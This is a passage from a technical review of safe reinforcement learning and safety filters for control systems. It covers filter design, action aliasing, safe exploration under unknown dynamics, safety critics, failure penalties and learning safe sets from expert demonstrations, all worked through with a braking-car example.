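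Of the 83 drivers, 29 drove with each of the two filters and 25 with none. The gradual filter intervened more often, during 30.3 per cent of the driving time against 19.7 per cent, but it changed the drivers' commands less, by 0.184 on average against 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each range from −1 to 1. Drivers felt more in control with it, found the ride smoother and were more satisfied. It also reduced failures compared with unassisted driving, but the differences between the two filters in failures and lap times were not statistically significant. So the evidence for gradual correction here concerns how it feels to drive with it. There is no proof that the learned values are right, and the participants felt no real acceleration.

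Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose a different kind of gradual correction, AutoSafe, for policies that are still learning. It executes a mixture,

(1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action,

where λ rises from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary. With a margin μ that runs from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary, the weight is

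λ = (e^(p(1 − μ)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The program learns the sharpness p together with the policy. Suppose the car's margin is h/v, capped at 1, and the safe action is full braking. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the margin is 0.5. With p = 1, λ is 0.38 and AutoSafe brakes a coasting car at 1.9 m/s². With p = 5, λ is 0.08 and the braking is only 0.4 m/s². Unlike the barrier filter, AutoSafe adds braking even when the driver already brakes enough. As a useful side effect, the mixing multiplies random exploration by 1 − λ, which reduces it as danger grows. If the monitor detects an imminent violation, AutoSafe executes the safe action alone.

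The tests compared it with a simplex switch, a barrier filter and unfiltered learning. The table gives the average return over five runs, with the average number of safety violations in brackets:

| Task | Unfiltered | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 448 (44) | 478 (0) |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −143 (13) | −131 (0) |
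| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 1 (2,437) | 18 (50) | 132 (877) | 741 (0) |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 13 (17,502) | 2,015 (0) |

The quadrotor results give the strongest support for smooth mixing. On the glucose task the simplex switch did slightly better, and for the four-legged robot the difference in return is small compared with the variation between runs. The barrier column is weaker evidence against barrier filters in general, because a valid barrier with an exact model would have prevented the violations, so something was wrong with the barriers, the model or the step length. AutoSafe also ran on a real cart and pole, at 50 decisions a second. It still needs a model-based safe controller, and a poor one limits what the policy can explore.

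### Does a filter stop a policy from learning well?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter need not reduce performance, although many researchers assume that any filter must. A perfect filter replaces every action that could lead out of the full recoverable set and leaves every other action alone. Every policy is therefore safe once filtered, and a policy that is already safe passes through unchanged. This means that the behaviours available behind the filter are exactly the safe ones, and the best of them is the best safe policy. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find it here, provided that training starts in the recoverable set and the filter stays on afterwards.

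The proof doesn't cover most of the filters described so far. A backup set usually leaves out some recoverable states, and a barrier filter changes actions that would have been safe, such as coasting briefly at 15 metres. Either can rule out the best safe policy. In experiments on a standard set of simulated tasks, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues found no violations during training and final performance at least as good as without a filter.

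The theorem also describes the end result of learning, not the learning process. In the AutoSafe study, the safe controller steered a cart to position 0, while the task rewarded a position 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. With the simplex switch, interventions declined for about 20,000 steps, then levelled off as learning stalled. With AutoSafe, the policy kept relying less on the safe controller.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) analyse one cause, which they call *action aliasing*, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When the car is at 15 metres and 10 m/s, the barrier filter changes proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² to 2.5 m/s². All three lead to the same next state and reward, so the program cannot learn from the outcome that 2 was closer to acceptable than 0.

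How much harm this does depends on where the filter is placed. Many learning programs train a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-term reward of each action, and then shift the policy's action in the direction that increases the estimate.

- With the filter in the environment, the critic judges the proposed action and has to discover the filter's effect from data. An exact critic would be flat between 0 and 2.5 m/s² and give no direction. A real critic is inexact, and its errors can still leave a slope that moves the policy.
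- With the filter in the policy, the critic judges only the corrected action, and the program calculates how that action responds to the proposal. Between 0 and 2.5 m/s² it doesn't respond at all, so the learning signal is exactly zero, however good or bad the critic is.

The best achievable return is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or part of the policy. For one common family of algorithms, which choose actions at random and whose critics judge only states, Markgraf and colleagues prove that each learning update is also identical. For an algorithm with a deterministic policy, the filter in the environment did clearly better on three of four tasks: a quadrotor, a building's energy supply and navigation around obstacles. The filter in the policy did slightly better on the fourth, a pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

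Penalising the size of the correction removes much of the problem. If the penalty is the squared difference, it is 6.25 for a proposal of 0 but only 0.25 for a proposal of 2, so the policy again has a direction in which to improve. When the filter is part of the policy, the program can add this penalty for each action separately or train a second critic to predict future penalties. The better of these two methods matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment on all four tasks. But a penalty also changes the policy's objective. It helped most where safe actions also served the task, as in balancing. In the navigation task, where the shortest route runs close to the obstacles, the penalties slightly lowered the return of the randomised algorithm. A large penalty weight also made the pendulum policy much worse when the filter was in the environment.

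AutoSafe reduces aliasing differently, by making the executed action depend on the proposed one everywhere except at the boundary, where λ reaches 1. When λ = 0.38, changing the proposal by 1 m/s² changes the car's braking by 0.62 m/s², so the policy can learn from the different consequences of proposing 0, 1 and 2 m/s².

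## How can a system learn its safe set while its dynamics are unknown?

A safety filter must predict where each action leads. A controller without a model has to learn this by acting, but it needs data about an action to determine whether that action is safe to try. Suppose the braking car's controller has no value for the braking limit a. It could measure a by braking hard at 10 m/s, but the distance it needs for a safe test depends on a.

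Two assumptions can break this circle. One is an *initial safe set*, a small group of states in which the controller can already avoid failure, such as rolling slowly far from the wall. The other is *regularity*, a limit on how abruptly the dynamics change from one state or action to the next. Without regularity, the system could not use a brake test at 5 m/s to predict braking at 6 m/s, because the brakes might fail completely at any untried speed.

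Suppose a car's brakes are known only to slow it at between 2.5 and 7.5 m/s². Even at the weakest braking in this range, the car stops from 5 m/s within 5 metres, so the controller can safely test the brakes at that speed with more than 5 metres of clear road ahead. The controller measures a deceleration of 5 m/s². If deceleration changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each m/s of speed, it must be between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s² at all speeds up to 10 m/s. The controller can then calculate, without having driven at 10 m/s, that the car can stop from that speed within 11.1 metres.

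### Pessimistic and optimistic sets

The *pessimistic set* contains the states from which a single policy avoids failure under every model consistent with the data. The *optimistic set* contains the states from which failure is avoidable under at least one of these models. If the true dynamics are among the models, the recoverable set lies between the two. Each measurement can rule out models, so the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks.

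| Known range of braking strength | Pessimistic boundary at 10 m/s | Optimistic boundary at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 7.5 m/s² | 20 m | 6.7 m |
| 4.5 to 5.5 m/s² | 11.1 m | 9.1 m |
| exactly 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m |

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, apply the same distinction to policies instead of states. Their controller fits a Gaussian process to its measurements, which gives a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for each state variable. The set M of plausible models contains every f with

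|f(x, u) − μ(x, u)| ≤ √β · σ(x, u)

for all states, actions and state variables. A model that fails this test once stays out of M for good. The factor β depends on a known bound on how strongly the dynamics can vary, and it ensures that M always contains the true dynamics with probability at least 1 − δ. The two sets of policies are then

pessimistic = {π : for every f in M, π respects all limits for H steps and ends in the known safe set},

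optimistic = {π : for at least one f in M, π does the same with a margin ε}.

Both conditions must hold for all noise within a stated bound. To close the gap between the sets, the controller repeats three steps:

1. It looks for a pessimistic policy that, according to at least one model in M, would visit a state and action where the models still disagree by more than a threshold.
2. It runs this policy and records what happens.
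3. It updates M, and stops once no such policy exists.

The controller doesn't know the dynamics, so it can't be sure of reaching the state it aims for, but it learns something either way. If the system follows the predicted path, the controller gets its measurement in the uncertain state. If the system leaves that path, the data from where it did so correct the prediction. For example, when the car brakes fully from 5 m/s, the most optimistic model predicts a stop within 1.7 metres. The car actually needs 2.5 metres, which shows that its braking limit is 5 m/s².

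Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays within its limits throughout and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. By then, the pessimistic set covers the policies that are safe with margin ε, with one important exception.

The guarantee covers only policies that a continuous path of safe policies connects to the pessimistic set. For example, a drone that has only flown to the left of a pillar can gradually move its route closer to the pillar, but it can't gradually move the route to the right side without some route in between hitting the pillar. If the air on the right might behave differently, safe flights on the left may never provide enough data to show that the right side is safe too. Any controller that must not risk failure has this limit, because it has to stay out of a separate safe region as long as the available data can't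 distinguish that region from an unsafe one.

The assumptions are also demanding. One fixed policy must keep the system inside the initial safe set under every plausible model, and the controller must be able to steer from any state in the set to any other. A car that can't reverse fails the second condition, because it can't return to a spot it has passed. Model errors also compound over a plan. If an error can double at each step, a small error made at every step can grow about a thousandfold in ten steps, so the model must be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

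The number of samples needed grows quickly too. For one common class of very smooth dynamics with n state variables, the method's upper bound is proportional to (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(2n), and the lower bound for any algorithm is proportional to (1/ε²)(log 1/ε)^(n/2). Prajapat and colleagues describe these bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with six state variables and ε = 0.01, those factors make the upper bound nearly a million times the lower bound, ignoring constants.

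Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the task needs only a small part of them. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward it can guarantee under every plausible model. When the two are close enough, it stops exploring, because more data could hardly improve the result. While exploring, it always keeps a safe way back to the initial set but doesn't have to return there between experiments.

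Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated racing car with four, each following a reference path. They measured accumulated tracking loss relative to a controller with perfect knowledge. Over ten runs on each vehicle, SageDynX's loss was about a tenth as large as that of either alternative, one of which never learned while the other explored first and turned to the task only after 500 or 1,000 steps. Computing a control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real driving. To reach this speed, the program checks a finite sample of models and considers only simple policies.

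### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Dyna-SAuR, Eisele and colleagues' method, gives up the guarantee to handle larger systems. It also starts from existing data, but it trains a safety filter to avoid any region where its model is unreliable, instead of calculating with every plausible model. The method works in rounds.

The program trains an ensemble of seven neural networks on the data collected so far. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next state. These predictions tend to be similar near the training data and to differ elsewhere.

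The program measures how much uncertainty this disagreement adds to each prediction. The *certain region* contains the state-action pairs for which this added uncertainty stays below a threshold.

The filter learns entirely inside the model, where crashes do no damage. It earns a reward of 1 for each step on which the system has not failed and stays in the certain region. If the system fails or leaves that region, the simulation ends with the same penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

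Once further training no longer lengthens the simulated runs, the program trains a control policy whose actions pass through the filter, partly in the model and partly on the real system. It then adds the new measurements to its data and begins the next round. With more data, the networks' predictions agree in more places, so the region counted as certain grows and the new filter can permit more actions.

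The filter's learned value Q has a concrete meaning, because it gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps until failure:

expected steps ≥ log_γ [ (1 − (1 − γ)Q) / 2 ].

For γ = 0.99, a value of 0 means at least 69 steps on average and a value of 50 at least 138.

Eisele and colleagues make the filter easier to learn by representing it as a vector z whose length lies between 0 and 1. The direction of z shows which actions are safer, and its length sets how many actions the filter rejects. If −1 means no braking and 1 means full braking for the car, a z of length 0.75 that points towards more braking requires at least 0.5 on this scale, or 3.75 m/s². During training, the program subtracts a small penalty for the length of z, because otherwise the filter could avoid failure by rejecting almost every action.

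The program also starts many simulations shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter may still be able to prevent it, and many in high-reward situations, where too strict a filter would do the most damage. Half of the proposed actions come from the current policy with added noise, and the other half are pure noise, so the filter has to handle actions from very different sources.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks. In CartPole, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal 4.1 units from the centre of a track that ended at 4.8 units. The pole could not tilt more than 0.42 radians (24 degrees). In Walker, a two-legged robot had to walk forward while keeping its height and torso angle within limits.

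| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 17 |
| Control inputs | 1 | 6 |
| Steps of initial data | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Failures during training | at most 1 per run | at least 100 times fewer than the other methods |
| Return | highest of the safe methods | level with the best safe method |
| Time to train one filter | 40 minutes | 7 hours |

These results come from ten runs per task. Dyna-SAuR also reduced failures by a factor of at least 100 on CartPole. The comparison included a method that penalises failures, one that learns a filter by direct interaction, and one with no safety mechanism. The last earned more reward than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks but failed far more often.

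The failure counts leave out failures during the initial data collection, which Eisele and colleagues ran without safety constraints. They used a simple balancing controller for CartPole and a partly trained walking policy for Walker, and took a random action at every second step. All the methods received the same amount of early experience, so the comparison is fair. Walker needed 4 million steps because the model has to be accurate for many combinations of its six control inputs. On a real robot, somebody would have to collect that much data first or use existing logs with enough variety.

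All seven networks could make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Eisele and colleagues checked this for the first five models of one CartPole run by comparing predictions with the simulator on two slices of the state space. Every tested pair in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the region where the models were accurate was considerably larger, so the criterion was cautious for CartPole. They did not report a similar check for Walker, where 17 dimensions leave much more room for shared errors.

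On Walker, the robot learned a walking gait that was absent from the initial data, but its return stopped improving. The program relies on the control policy to gather useful data as it runs, instead of seeking out uncertain states as Prajapat and colleagues' method does. Eisele and colleagues suggest active exploration as a remedy.

### Safety critics and Recovery RL

Other methods do without a model and learn from failures directly. They train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates how likely the system is to fail after a given action. Let c(x) be 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The critic learns

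Q_risk(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) · γ · average of Q_risk(x′, u′),

where x′ is the next state and u′ is the policy's next action. With γ = 1 this is the probability that the policy will ever fail. With γ < 1, a certain failure k steps ahead counts as γ^k. The safety value function V describes the best possible control, whereas the safety critic describes whichever policy it is trained on.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues) uses such a critic to switch between two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety. If the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead and tries to reduce the estimated risk. Both the critic and the recovery policy learn beforehand from recorded failures. People can produce these failures under controlled conditions, for instance by gently tipping over a glass,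 so that the robot doesn't have to learn by knocking one off a table.

After an intervention, the program pairs the outcome with the action the task policy proposed, not the one the recovery policy carried out. The task policy thus learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, it rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of successes to failures, after adding 1 to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 80 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 12 times higher on a physical surgical robot that had to steer around a forbidden zone. The score doesn't show how many failures occurred, since 10 successes with no failures and 109 successes with 9 failures both score 11. Each result comes from only three runs, and the method has no formal guarantee. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling others, Recovery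 RL still worked well with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, but not with fewer than 1,000.

A critic trained on a poor policy overestimates risk. Suppose the car's task policy always coasts until it is 5 metres from the wall. Starting 12 metres away at 10 m/s, the car crashes after about 1.3 seconds, so the critic assigns that state a high risk even though it is recoverable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare this to a learner who has driven off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. The learner then avoids them and never gets the practice that would correct this belief.

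Zhang and colleagues train the critic on the recovery policy, so it estimates whether an expert could still save the car after the learner's next action. They object that the critic in Recovery RL evaluates the task policy alone. According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, it evaluates the task and recovery policies together. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a poor task policy can still raise the estimated risk.

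If the recovery policy is optimal and nothing is random, this critic separates doomed from recoverable states exactly. The risk is 0 from a recoverable state. From a doomed state, every policy fails within some number of steps H, so the risk is at least γ^H, and any threshold between these two values works. For the car at speeds up to 20 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, H is 40. With γ = 0.99, every doomed state has a risk of at least 0.67, so the critic can tolerate fairly large errors. With γ = 0.9, the risk can be as low as 0.015, so even a small error can hide a coming crash.

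Recorded data rarely include every action, and a network may greatly underestimate the risk of an action missing from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the critic only on actions in the data. They still let the recovery policy try other actions when all those in the data are unsafe, because an untried action might prevent a crash.

In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) use the undiscounted safety Bellman equation to learn a function of state and action from recorded transitions. A filter can use this function to judge an action without predicting the next state. The equation has many solutions, but He and colleagues prove that any exact solution that accepts at least one action in at least one state describes a set in which the system can remain. The solutions differ only in how much of the safe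 set they leave out, so the method adds a training term that favours larger sets. Too much weight on this term could make states look safe when failure is unavoidable. The proof doesn't apply to a network with learning errors, and He and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for that case.

### How large must a failure penalty be?

Many programs subtract a penalty p from the ordinary reward when the system fails, instead of learning a separate critic. *Safe Value Functions* proves that if the system is deterministic and the penalty is large enough, the policy with the highest value never fails from a recoverable state, and a threshold on the value gives the whole viability kernel.

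The reason is that the penalty affects the two kinds of state differently. Let J(x) be the highest discounted reward that a safe policy can earn from a recoverable state x. A safe policy never pays the penalty, so the state's value can't fall below J(x), however large p is. In a doomed state, every policy pays. If failure comes within T steps at the latest, and G is the most reward that a policy could collect before then, the value is at most

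G − p · γ^T.

Raising p pushes this bound down without limit. Once

p > (G − lowest J) / γ^T,

every doomed state has a lower value than every recoverable one, and any threshold between the two groups separates them. To guarantee that the best policy is also safe, the step-by-step version of the theorem needs one more term, for the reward earned on the step into a doomed state.

The paper illustrates this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives over the near edge, it gains 1 point per second while falling, then breaks on the floor. This reward is badly designed because the robot gains points by falling. If the shelf is 1 metre long, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s, the fall takes one second, and a reward loses about 63 per cent of its weight for each second of delay, the required penalty is about 4.4.

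| Penalty p | Highest value of a doomed state | Lowest value of a recoverable state | Can a threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | −0.91 | no |
| 5 | −1.21 | −0.99 | yes |
| 10 | −3.05 | −0.99 | yes |

With a penalty of 1, a robot at the edge does better by jumping, and some falling states have a higher value than some states on the shelf. With a penalty of 10, the robot stays on the shelf, and any threshold from −3 to −1 identifies the recoverable states. A threshold of 0 would be wrong, because nearly every state on the shelf has a negative value.

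The required penalty grows exponentially with the time between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure itself. If the robot's fall lasted three seconds instead of one, the penalty would need to be about 39. The car may take up to 40 steps to hit something after the impact becomes unavoidable. Over 40 steps, dividing by γ^T multiplies the penalty by 1.5 if γ is 0.99 but by 68 if γ is 0.9. Penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, such as the robot leaving the shelf, instead of the impact therefore allows a smaller penalty.

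The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite earned a reward whenever it was close to its target altitude, even if it was moving far too fast to stay there. With a penalty of 1, some doomed states still had higher values than recoverable ones, and the penalty had to rise to 111 to prevent this. A different reward, which punished high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136. The threshold then had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, a range too narrow to find by guessing. With no task reward, any positive penalty is enough and the threshold is 0, so a separate value function for safety is much easier to use.

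The theorem describes the exact solution, but a program that learns from real experience encounters the penalty only when it fails. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so a very large penalty can distort the values of nearby recoverable states. It is still unknown whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for such networks.

Penalties also work badly when some risk is acceptable. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can stay put for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the dangerous action 10 per cent of the time. But the agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the same value, so optimising value doesn't favour the best policy.

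### Does the estimate have to be conservative?

Most of these methods reject some safe actions to avoid accepting a fatal one. The usual justification is that safety is guaranteed only for an inner approximation, a set that lies entirely within the true safe set. The pessimistic set and the certain region are both inner approximations, and both start out much smaller than necessary.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, show that this caution is sometimes unnecessary. They consider a filter for one fixed policy π, which they call the nominal policy. In each state, the filter chooses the permitted action closest to π(x). Let u*(x) be the action it would choose if it knew exactly which actions keep the system recoverable. The *critical set* then contains every pair (x, u) for which

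- x is recoverable,
- u leads to a doomed or failed state, and
- u is at least as close to π(x) as u*(x) is.

They prove that a learned constraint (a closed set of permitted pairs) containing all the correct choices u*(x) produces exactly the right filtered policy if and only if it excludes the critical set. The constraint may wrongly permit any number of other fatal actions, because the filter always chooses a better match.

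At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the driver proposes 2 m/s², the correct choice is 2.5, which is 0.5 away, and the critical actions are those from 1.5 up to 2.5 m/s². A learned constraint that also permits everything from 0 to 1.4 m/s² is badly wrong, but the filter still chooses 2.5 because it is closer to the proposal. If the driver proposes 3 m/s², no action is critical in this state, and the constraint only has to permit 3.

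This also simplifies exploration, because the program can just follow the filter's current choice. If the constraint wrongly permits a critical action, the filter will sooner or later select it, and the program will learn to exclude it. Massiani and colleagues tested this on the simulated spaceship of Heim and colleagues. After 20 episodes and 196 samples with a simple linear policy, the filtered actions differed from the ideal ones by 2 per cent of the action range on average and by 10 per cent at most. But the learned constraint left out 43 per cent of the viable actions. When the policy chose actions at random, almost any fatal action could be critical, so the program had to learn nearly the whole viable set and left out only 9 per cent of it.

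The experiment supports the claim that a constraint needn't be accurate everywhere. It is weaker evidence that permitting too much does no harm, because the learned constraint for the linear policy was mostly too small. The program also learned by failing, four times in the 20 episodes. The theorem describes which constraints are good enough at the end of learning but doesn't give a safe way to find them, so it addresses a different problem from Prajapat and colleagues' guarantee, which covers the learning period.

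The result also depends on the nominal policy staying the same. A constraint that wrongly permits coasting at 10.5 metres is harmless if the driver always proposes 3 m/s², but if a new driver proposes 0, the filter lets the car coast into the wall. A reinforcement learning program keeps changing its policy, so its filter has to exclude any fatal action that a later version might propose.

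## What do expert demonstrations reveal about the safe set?

Learning from failures requires somebody to cause them, whereas recordings of skilled operators are often easy to get. But an expert who never crashes has never been in a doomed state. The recordings therefore contain only safe states, and a program must infer which states are doomed.

Suppose we record a careful driver who approaches the wall many times and always brakes at 3 m/s². At 10 m/s he starts braking at least 16.7 metres from the wall, although the car could stop within 10, so the recordings contain no state at 10 m/s closer than 16.7 metres. We can't tell from the recordings that a crash at that speed is unavoidable only in the last 10 metres, and that the driver avoided the 6.7 metres before that out of habit.

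A program can fill this gap by treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe, or by identifying states the expert avoided even though visiting them would have led to a higher reward.

### Staying close to the expert's states

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, take the first approach. They assume that the dynamics are known and that an engineer can tell which states have already failed. What they learn is a control barrier function h, whose limited rate of decrease keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0. The method has three steps:

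1. It draws a ball of radius ε around every expert state. Together, the balls form a region D. The engineer has to choose ε small enough that D contains no failed states.
2. It surrounds D with a thin ring, samples states there and labels them unsafe, although nobody has checked whether they are.
3. It trains h to satisfy three constraints:

h(x) ≥ γ₁ at the expert states,

h(x) ≤ −γ₂ at the ring samples,

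∇h · f(x, u) ≥ −κh(x) + γ₃ at each expert state x, where u is the action the expert took there.

The third constraint is the usual barrier condition with an extra margin. It uses the expert's action as evidence that a suitable action exists, so the program doesn't have to search for one.

Training enforces these constraints only at the sampled points, so the margins γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ are used to extend them to the points in between. Suppose h changes by at most L per unit of distance and every point of the ring is within ε′ of a sample. Then h is negative on the whole ring if ε′ < γ₂/L. Similar conditions link ε to γ₁ and γ₃. When all these conditions hold, the learned set lies inside D and a controller can keep the system in it. The learned set then contains no doomed states, although D may. For example, a ball of radius 0.5 around the car at 10.1 metres and 10 m/s includes the doomed state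 at 9.7 metres.

In a test with two state variables, Robey and colleagues used ε = 0.017 and γ₁ = 0.1, so h could change by at most 6 per unit of distance near the expert states. The expert's states filled a ring-shaped region around the origin, and D extended from a radius of 0.13 to 0.47. The learned set extended only from about 0.23 to 0.40, roughly half of D's area, because h takes some distance to fall from 0.1 to −0.3. The method allows for this by dropping the first constraint for expert states near the edge. The learned set also leaves out the middle, even though it is safe. Robey and colleagues suggest not placing unsafe samples in a region like this if the system can leave it only through the learned set.

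As with grid methods, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At this spacing, a six-dimensional unit cube needs about 47 billion. Robey and colleagues reply that experts visit only a small part of the space. They tried the method on two simulated aircraft with six state variables in total, using demonstrations from an automatic controller and from people who steered both aircraft in a web game. From every starting position tested, both learned barriers kept the aircraft apart. But they verified all the theorem's conditions only for the two-variable system. In the aircraft test, they also took the unsafe samples from the known minimum distance between the aircraft instead of inferring which states were dangerous.

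The third constraint is easiest to satisfy where the expert's action moves the system directly away from danger, so demonstrating recoveries from near the boundary is more useful than demonstrating driving that never comes close to it.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey et al., 2021) extends the method to imperfect models and measurements. It tightens the barrier condition by the largest effect the errors could have. For example, if h changes by 2 per unit of distance and the model's prediction of the motion can be off by 0.1, h has to satisfy the condition with a margin of 0.2.

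They also replace the artificial ring with expert states at the edge of the data, which the program relabels as unsafe. To find them, it counts how many other states have each expert state among their 200 nearest neighbours, and picks those with counts below a threshold. In a lane-keeping test in the driving simulator CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues set the threshold so that the program relabelled 40 per cent of the states the expert had safely visited. Even so, one run on a course outside the training data ended in a collision. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm accepts a barrier that meets the conditions "satisfactorily", and Lindemann and colleagues concede that meeting all of them may be impossible in practice.

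### Safe sets from completed tasks

Another way to stay near the data is to count a state as safe if the robot has already completed its task from there, since it can avoid failure by doing the same again. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LS3*, build such a set for robots that rely on camera images. A neural network compresses each image into a latent, a list of 32 numbers, and a classifier uses the latent to estimate whether the state is in the safe set.

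An unsuccessful run may have gone wrong only at the end, so its earlier states may still be safe. The classifier's training target for each state is therefore the larger of two numbers. The first is 1 if the state belongs to a successful run and 0 otherwise. The second is slightly less than the classifier's own output for the next state. A state that leads to one the classifier already scores as safe keeps a high score, even if the run later failed.

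The robot may leave this set while it explores. At every step, it plans several actions ahead but carries out only the first. The plan must end in the safe set with high probability and avoid known obstacles on the way. Each new success adds states to the set, so the robot can gradually explore further.

Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version that didn't have to end its plans in the safe set. The table shows averages over ten training runs in simulation:

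| Task | Completed, with safe set | Completed, without | Violations, with safe set | Violations, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point around an obstacle | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The safe set helped the robot complete all three tasks, but it reduced violations only slightly on the hardest one. A competing program that used Recovery RL violated the constraints in only 5.4 per cent of the block-pushing runs, though it also completed fewer of them than LS3 did (46.6 per cent). Wilcox and colleagues think the Recovery RL program spent less time near the states where violations happen. LS3 learns about safety from recorded violations as well as demonstrations.

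A completed task is also weak evidence that the states visited had a safety margin. If a driver coasts at 10 m/s until exactly 10 metres from the wall and then brakes perfectly, the run succeeds and the state at 10 metres enters the safe set, although it is only marginally safe.

### Inferring what the expert gave up

*Inverse constraint learning* uses the expert's goal as additional evidence. If a driver in a hurry brakes, he must have a reason, because braking delays him. The program takes as input the reward that the expert was trying to earn and looks for a constraint that explains why the expert didn't earn more.

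Qadri and colleagues study a version by Kim and colleagues that works as a game between two players. The first player trains a policy for each task that earns as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint. The second player then chooses a new constraint, a cost c(x) for each state, that penalises these policies as heavily as possible compared with the experts:

new c = the c that maximises the sum over tasks k of [ J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) ].

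Here π_k is the learned policy for task k, π_k^E is the expert's policy, and J is a policy's average total cost per trajectory. In practice, the second player is a classifier trained to tell the two groups of states apart. The players take turns for several rounds.

For the car, the reward could be the distance covered in a given time. The first round has no constraint, so the learned policy coasts through the state at 8 metres and 10 m/s. The experts never visit this state, so it gets a high cost, and the next policy has to avoid it.

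### Why the result is the tube and not the failure set

Qadri and colleagues show that, at best, this procedure finds the backward reachable tube, which includes the doomed states as well as the failure set (here, the wall). Researchers had commonly assumed that it finds only the failure set.

Their lemma compares an expert who avoids only the failure set F with one who avoids the whole tube B. A policy that enters B can't avoid entering F later, so a policy that never enters F never enters B either. The converse holds because F is part of B. Both experts therefore choose from the same policies, and the best ones are the same. For example, a driver who thinks only of avoiding the wall produces the same recordings as one who thinks of stopping distances.

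The argument has two gaps. With disturbances, a state in the tube leads to failure only if the worst disturbance occurs. When the tube allows for a slope that weakens the brakes, an expert on a level road can pass through some of its states and still stop in time. The lemma therefore holds only if the expert always prepares for the worst disturbance. The recording must also last long enough for any unavoidable collision to happen. If a task ends at a finish line 5 metres from the wall, a driver can cross it at 10 m/s without a collision, and the recording will contain states from which the driver could no longer stop in time.

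The theorem built on this lemma covers a single round of the game. It assumes that both the expert and the learner are rewarded for varying their actions, in addition to the task reward. The learner has no constraint yet, so it visits every state with some probability. The expert visits every state outside B with some probability and none inside. If ρ_L(x) and ρ_E(x) measure how often each of them visits x, the best possible classifier is

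c(x) = log( ρ_L(x) / ρ_E(x) ).

The cost is 0.69 at states the learner visits twice as often as the expert. It is infinite at states the expert never visits, so B is exactly the set of states with infinite cost.

### When the expert doesn't go everywhere

The theorem requires the expert to visit every recoverable state, because it assigns an infinite cost to any state the expert never visits, whatever the reason. If a driver always coasts as long as possible and then brakes fully, demonstrations from many different starting points would cover the whole recoverable set. The learned boundary at 10 m/s would then be at 10 metres, compared with 16.7 metres for the careful driver.

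Under this assumption the reward hardly matters, since every gap in the expert's data is unsafe by definition. When coverage is incomplete, the reward matters because only states that the learner has some reason to visit are penalized. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and recommend combining many tasks so that one expert's routes fill the gaps left by another's. This helps with places that lie off a particular route, but if every driver keeps the same margin, the combined recordings still contain nothing close to the boundary. The learned set may then be closer to the truly safe states than to the recoverable ones, but its margin reflects the drivers' habits rather than a stated range of delays and brake faults.

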